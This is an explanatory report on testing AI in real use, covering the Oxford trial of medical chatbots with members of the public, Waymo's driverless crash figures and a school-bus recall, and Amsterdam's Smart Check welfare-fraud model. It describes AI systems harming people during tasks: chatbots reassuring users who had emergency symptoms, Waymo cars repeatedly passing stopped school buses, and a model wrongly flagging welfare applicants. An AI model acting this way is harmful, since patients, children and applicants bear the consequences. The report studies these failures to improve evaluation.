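The researchers recruited participants online between August and October 2024, matched each group to the UK population, and paid everyone £2.25. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They then said which service they needed and which conditions had led them to that choice. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

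A trial is a harder test when its control group gets a realistic alternative instead of nothing. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot made hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but standard written materials worked just as well.

A technical fault stopped two of the models from replying, so Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants and changed their planned rule for when to stop collecting data. Another 101 people dropped out after starting, in similar numbers from each group, which makes serious bias unlikely. The researchers added the tests of the models alone after preregistration, so the comparison between groups of people is the stronger evidence.

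### What people got from the chatbots

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group's 47% success rate means odds of 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives the chatbot users odds of about 0.50, or a success rate of 33.5%. The control group was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

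Chatbots made no detectable difference to the care people chose. All the groups did better than the 20% expected from guessing, but most answers were wrong, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because many participants gave two responses and the tests treated all responses as independent.

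In an online summary, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". In this trial, that was true for identifying medical conditions, but it overstates the result for choosing care. Choosing care arguably matters more, because a patient who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to the staff.

Ten scenarios are also a small sample of medicine. The margins above apply only to performance on these ten, just as benchmark accuracy applies only to a fixed set of questions. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and note that results might differ for rarer ones.

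### Where the right answer got lost

Performance fell at two stages. In conversations with users, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, on average about 26 percentage points lower than when the models had the whole scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, a further fall of at least 34 points on average.

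The researchers read 30 conversations to study the first fall, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. One person with the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% interval for nine out of 30 runs from about 15% to 49%.

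The models also made mistakes. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the symptoms. Another gave a user in Britain a partial US phone number to call, and then Australia's emergency number. Some users recovered from such errors by bringing the conversation back to their symptoms.

The models' advice was mixed, so the second fall can't be blamed entirely on users ignoring good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were on the doctors' lists. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at identifying the good suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident.

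Part of the gap between people and the models alone may come from the scoring. One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, which favours long lists, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more than a person does. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, quoted by heise, finds the comparison somewhat misleading because people with expertise had probably written the models' queries. The models were in fact given the same scenario text that participants read, but doctors had written it and included all the necessary facts. The 94.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit that few real conversations would reach.

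Two conversations with GPT-4o about bleeding around the brain ended in opposite advice. One user described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested that this was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other user reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had. GPT-4o told this user to seek emergency care.

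Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency, but the biostatistician Lumley (2026) explains in *Medical chatbots* that the second message contained more information, because a sudden onset is itself a warning sign. GPT-4o therefore had good reason to treat the second message as more urgent. Its error was to reassure the first user, since a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis, which it mentioned to the second user. Lumley argues that doctors learn what to ask as part of their training, and that a chatbot could in principle learn this too.

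### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

Trials with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes would have revealed the same problem. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the answer key, and compared each model's exam score for a scenario with the results of people who had used that model on the same scenario. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. More importantly, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with human results, and some exam scores above 80% were paired with human results below 20%.

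A few of the exam scores were unreliable because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain, and this noise would weaken any correlation. The study also tested only three models, too few to establish whether models with higher exam scores generally help people more. It better supports the conclusion that exam scores did not predict which medical problems people would get wrong.

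The second substitute replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. It read the scenario, described the symptoms in plain language to one of the three models, and then answered the two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their choices of care were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

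The researchers then fitted a line relating simulated accuracy to human accuracy across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people would also be expected to score ten points higher. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care. They were all slightly below zero for naming conditions, with uncertainties of ±0.29 to ±0.51, so there may be a weak relationship that ten scenarios were too few to detect.

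This is evidence against one simulator, which used a single model and set of instructions. A better one might predict people more accurately, but its makers would have to show that by comparing it with people. This matters more now that developers use simulated users to train and evaluate assistants, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). The paper warns that the choice of conversations used to build a simulator may affect researchers' conclusions about the assistant. Field testing of the kind NIST tried in ARIA avoids this problem by using people from the start.

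### Old models and acted-out symptoms

OpenAI responded that the trial tested a model it had since phased out. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes the company as saying that current models answer health questions significantly better. According to OpenAI's internal data, they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

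Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2025 or 2026. Tests without human users suggest that some weaknesses persist in models newer than GPT-4o. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of 112 responses and GPT-5 in 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product, which recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in the same study's borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice changed when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. These tests used written cases, so they cannot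 show how well people would do with the models of late 2026.

The best evidence that a different kind of chatbot could help comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before giving a diagnosis. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate, meaning that their five most likely diagnoses more often included the one a clinician had given the user. They did about equally well whether they followed the standard questions taught to medical students or chose their own.

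Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot's lists with those of doctors who had read the same conversations. The chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate, with odds of success 2.56 times as high. However, the doctors could not ask their own questions, and only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis to check the lists against.

The study supports having chatbots interview their users, which addresses the first of the two falls in the Oxford trial. It provides no evidence about the second, because it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses rather than the user's decision. People may find it just as hard to choose from a list of five possible diagnoses. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

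Ethan Goh of Stanford University also objects that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own, The Star reports. A real patient can answer questions that a written scenario leaves open and has more at stake than the trial's £2.25 payment, but may also be frightened or in pain. Having participants act as patients weakens the trial's external validity but not the comparison between groups, because the control group was acting too.

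Real conversations nevertheless show some of the same problems. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 of them and found that people left out context and asked leading questions that invite a chatbot to agree. Bean and colleagues published the Oxford trial's data, scenarios and code, so other researchers can look for further explanations.

### AI in working clinics

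Studies in clinics use real patients instead of actors, and often put a professional between the patient and the AI. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a practice in Boston. One hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent appointment, and their doctor received the transcript. A supervising physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Independent doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but found AMIE's plans less practical and cost-effective.

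These results are encouraging for a first study. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3.6%. Staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints. It also had no control group, so it could not establish whether talking to AMIE left patients better off.

Patients at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes during the visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

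*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

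After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw figures point the other way because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic 585 of 675 patients were in the control group, while at another 329 of 353 were in the AI group. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates mix that difference with the effect of the tool. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but is compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

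Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. Reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. But antibiotic prescribing for fever did not improve measurably, and neither did care for high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

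As in Oxford, the final decision did not always reflect good advice. The experts judged 91.8% of 1,000 serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Always following the alerts would also be risky, since 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined this risk with 46 doctors, who did not know that some of the AI's answers were wrong. The AI made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept some of its mistakes.

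One of Penda's clinical officers told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, and that without it the child would have gone home. One story doesn't show how often this happens, but the trial might also have missed the benefit, because a child with an undetected heart defect may seem well for the next 14 days. Deaths and hospital admissions would be more meaningful outcomes than treatment failure, but only 31 of the patients analysed died or were admitted. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

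## Waymo: safety evidence from driving on public roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

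### How many miles without a death would be enough?

The Nairobi trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions. Comparing the fatal crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers also takes a lot of data, because human drivers travel a very long way between fatal crashes.

Suppose a car has a chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

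(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

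That is a minimum, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take many more miles. If its death rate were 20% lower, a study would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are far more common, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but mostly as a commercial service, so it gathered much of the evidence after the public was already exposed to the risk.

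### What the crash figures can and cannot settle

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. On its website, Waymo now applies the same methods to nearly five times as many miles.

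The intervals below are calculated from crash counts, which can be worked out from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided given on the website. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
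| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The data are ample for injuries and airbag deployments, and fairly strong for serious injuries, although the serious-injury result depends on three crashes. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. Two more confirmed serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction in such crashes from 95% to 91%.

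Data on deaths are still limited. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for them because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports covering Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

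At that rate, we would expect human drivers to have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. At most three of Waymo's confirmed crashes were fatal, since its most serious category includes deaths. But even at the human rate, three or fewer fatal crashes would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the evidence on deaths is encouraging but not conclusive.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

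One possible explanation is that driverless cars brake abruptly and other drivers run into them. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes of this kind, the Waymo was the car in front 13 times out of 15. But other drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars (with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often), so there is no sign that Waymo's braking causes more of these crashes than human driving does.

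### How the human baseline changes the answer

Journeys are not randomly assigned to Waymo or human drivers, so the comparison can be no more reliable than the human baseline. Waymo builds this baseline from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties it serves. It excludes freeways, where its cars have driven little so far, and makes three other choices about the baseline.

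Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers have to use crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because Waymo's mileage includes only its own cars. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Using the crash rate would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides human drivers' injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those results probably understate its advantage somewhat.

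**Location.** Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and taxis spend more time in them. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each area by its own driving there:

baseline = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

An imaginary city has 6 crashes per million miles driven in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If residents drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average rate is 2.8. If a taxi company drives 70% of its miles there, the fair baseline is 4.8. A company with 1 crash per million miles could report a reduction of 64% against the residents' average or 79% against the fair baseline.

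Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, made neither of the last two adjustments to the human rates. Comparing their baseline with Waymo's shows how much those adjustments can matter.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | IIHS's rate | IIHS's rate ÷ 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
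| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The correction for under-reporting is enough to explain the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's baseline is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. The two sources cover different years, but geography is probably the main reason, because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its taxis drive most.

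Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 90% below Waymo's own human baseline, 64% below the IIHS rate corrected for under-reporting, and 47% below the uncorrected IIHS rate. The last comparison understates the reduction because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported injuries for humans. Weighting by location is reasonable for a taxi service, so the true reduction is probably closer to Waymo's figure. Because all three comparisons favor Waymo, the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

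Neither baseline adjusts for the time of day, and both include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with these baselines is the right way to judge whether it makes today's roads safer, but it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a modern car.

### Who has checked the results?

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check because it dealt with under-reporting in the opposite way. The researchers read the reports on driverless cars and removed incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than raising the estimate of human crashes. They reduced 1,692 federal records from several companies to 736 distinct crashes, and judged that 159 of these were, or might have been, worth reporting. Sixty-four involved Waymo cars without a driver.

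On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where the lack of a location adjustment probably biased the comparison against Waymo. In Austin the rate was about the same as for humans, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the study still relied on Waymo for the number of miles.

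Unlike Waymo's crash counts, claims by other road users against a car's insurer partly reflect who was at fault. The reinsurance company Swiss Re compared such claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having modern vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage.

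Swiss Re did this work with Waymo. Its earlier study, which covered 3.8 million miles, had six authors, three of whom worked at Waymo. The analysis is therefore not fully independent, although the claims data come from a different source than the crash reports.

Waymo's results do not apply to other companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for ride-hailing services. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, while Cruise, then a rival, had significantly more. The comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and less than a million for Cruise.

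### Do empty cars explain the difference?

Driverless taxis are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of their 64 crashes in the IIHS study.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all the companies that operate driverless cars to estimate how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. Among comparable crashes, 65.6% of those with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28.1% of those with driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the driverless figure rose to 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

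This finding concerns how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's 82% reduction isn't real. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer violent collisions as well as fewer occupants.

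### A repeated fault that the average does not reveal

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the software could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it.

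On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The recall was a software update, and Waymo told NHTSA it had already updated every affected car by 17 November. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the agency replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

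Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that a query is not a finding. The update may have had some effect even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 170.7 million in all the years before, so violations could rise even if the rate per mile fell. Publicity may also have led schools to report more of them. However, if the reports are correct, the update did not eliminate the fault.

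Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because a citation requires someone to catch the violation, and schools were closed for part of that period.

The violations did not affect Waymo's excellent figures in the table above because those figures count only crashes. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Even if one of the violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's total for that category would have risen from three to four, and its reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

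Waymo's cars share software, so a fault that makes them pass school buses illegally can recur across the fleet, much as an AI agent may fail on the same kind of request every time. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but each makes a separate mistake. A shared fault is more worrying for children on school bus routes, but it is also easier to test. Before each update, Waymo or an outside evaluator could stage encounters with a stopped bus, varying the road, the traffic and the position of the children. These tests would provide more evidence about this fault than another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.

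### Which version of the software do the miles describe?

Waymo changes its software and hardware over time, but most of its analysis combines all its driverless miles. A passenger wants to know how safe the current version is, and a long record from older versions can hide a decline in safety.

Suppose older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.65 injury crashes per million miles, and a new version has driven 20 million miles at twice that rate. The combined rate would be 0.70, so the published reduction in injury crashes against Waymo's baseline of 3.77 would fall only from 83% to 81%.

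Waymo replies that researchers often combine versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the miles between them makes the results less precise. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown so fast. The results have also been fairly stable, since Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%.

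Combining miles from different versions makes sense for rare outcomes because it gives a more precise estimate. If a new version drove 20 million miles without a serious injury, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 per million miles. That is below the human rate of 0.21 but about 14 times Waymo's combined rate, so a large deterioration could go unnoticed. The case for combining is much weaker for injuries of all severities, which are more common. In the example above, the new version would have about 26 injury crashes compared with 13 for the old one, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

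Waymo could now make such comparisons quickly. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that rate, they would cover 20 million in about five weeks. The mileage file on Waymo's website is organised by location, and adding the software version would let outsiders check each update.

Road data also arrive too late to help decide whether a new version should go on the road. Waymo uses a "safety case" for that decision, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from tests and simulations. Waymo does not present its crash statistics as proof of this, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a driverless fleet safe.

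### Monitoring other companies

Waymo publishes its mileage, the identifiers of the crashes it counts and the data behind its location adjustment, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. They cannot do this for most of its competitors, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

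Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with separate figures for cars with a human supervisor. They also want a single record for each crash and fewer redactions. Researchers now have to read the companies' descriptions one by one, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable.

Classifying the crash descriptions with a language model can also give unreliable results. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this and compared its classifications with the damage recorded elsewhere in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the wording of the descriptions, which the companies operating the cars write themselves.

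## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an impact assessment followed by a live trial

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Before using it on live cases, the city assessed its risks, consulted outside bodies and tested it for bias. In those tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the city corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead appeared to wrongly flag Dutch citizens more often, and the city dropped the project that November.

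### How an impact assessment works

Waymo's crash figures describe harm that has already happened. An impact assessment tries to anticipate harm, so that an organisation can prevent it or abandon the project. For a model like Smart Check, the usual steps are:

1. Describe the system, its purpose and how staff will use it. "Catching fraud" and "keeping people out of debt" might justify different models.
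2. Identify everyone it may affect, including applicants' children and people who might not apply because they fear an investigation.
3. List the possible harms and rate how likely and how severe each one is.
4. Choose measures to reduce them, such as removing a feature or having a person check every flag.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and record who decided.
6. Review the assessment when the system changes or new evidence arrives.

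Organisations often rate a harm's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A late payment might score 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving 8, while a false accusation that puts a family into debt might score 1 and 5, giving 5. The late payment then ranks higher, although most people would want the city to prevent the accusation first. Such scores help to sort a long list of harms, but they can't show which harms are tolerable.

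The standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives general guidance on the procedure for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, including when to carry out an assessment and how to document it. According to the British standards body's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (BSI, 2025), the standard also includes a template and a classification of harms and benefits.

Canada's federal government instead requires a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The weighted answers add up to a score that sets the project's impact level (Government of Canada, 2025). The rule also covers systems that only support an administrative decision about a client, so a Canadian Smart Check would have needed an assessment even though a person made the final decision.

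The Dutch human rights assessment (IAMA) relies on discussion more than scoring. Officials, lawyers and technical staff work through questions about a system's purpose, data and use, then consider whether any interference with human rights is necessary and proportionate. The EU AI Act separately requires a fundamental rights assessment for some uses. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* reports that Amsterdam completed an IAMA, a data protection assessment and a separate AI impact assessment for Smart Check.

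### Why the city built Smart Check

Much of the public evidence about Smart Check comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes how the city screened applications without the model. A caseworker looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could request bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

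The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city aimed to keep them out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

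Amsterdam also knew how badly such projects could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city had once used its own "Fraud Scorecard", which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

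Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to the result. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those scoring above 0.56. An enforcement employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the final decision.

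The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been harsher on one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias. Leaving out nationality would not prevent this if other features correlated with it. The past cases were also unrepresentative, since investigators had judged more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

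### The reviewers who approved and the council that objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in late 2021.

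In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms. It also argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, of every 1,000 people whose personal data the city processed, 970 would have committed no fraud.

The city's own account, *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), calls the council's input valuable. It reports that the developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory variables and taking more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. Pulitzer Center confirms that the city cut the number of variables and dropped age. So the council changed the model's design but did not persuade the city to abandon the project.

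### Four ways to count the same mistakes

The city tested the first version of the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Some of the flagged applications did not need investigating (false positives).

The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share":

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / all applicants in the group

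This measures a group's share of the burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares it with three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
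| False positive rate: share of applicants not needing investigation whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

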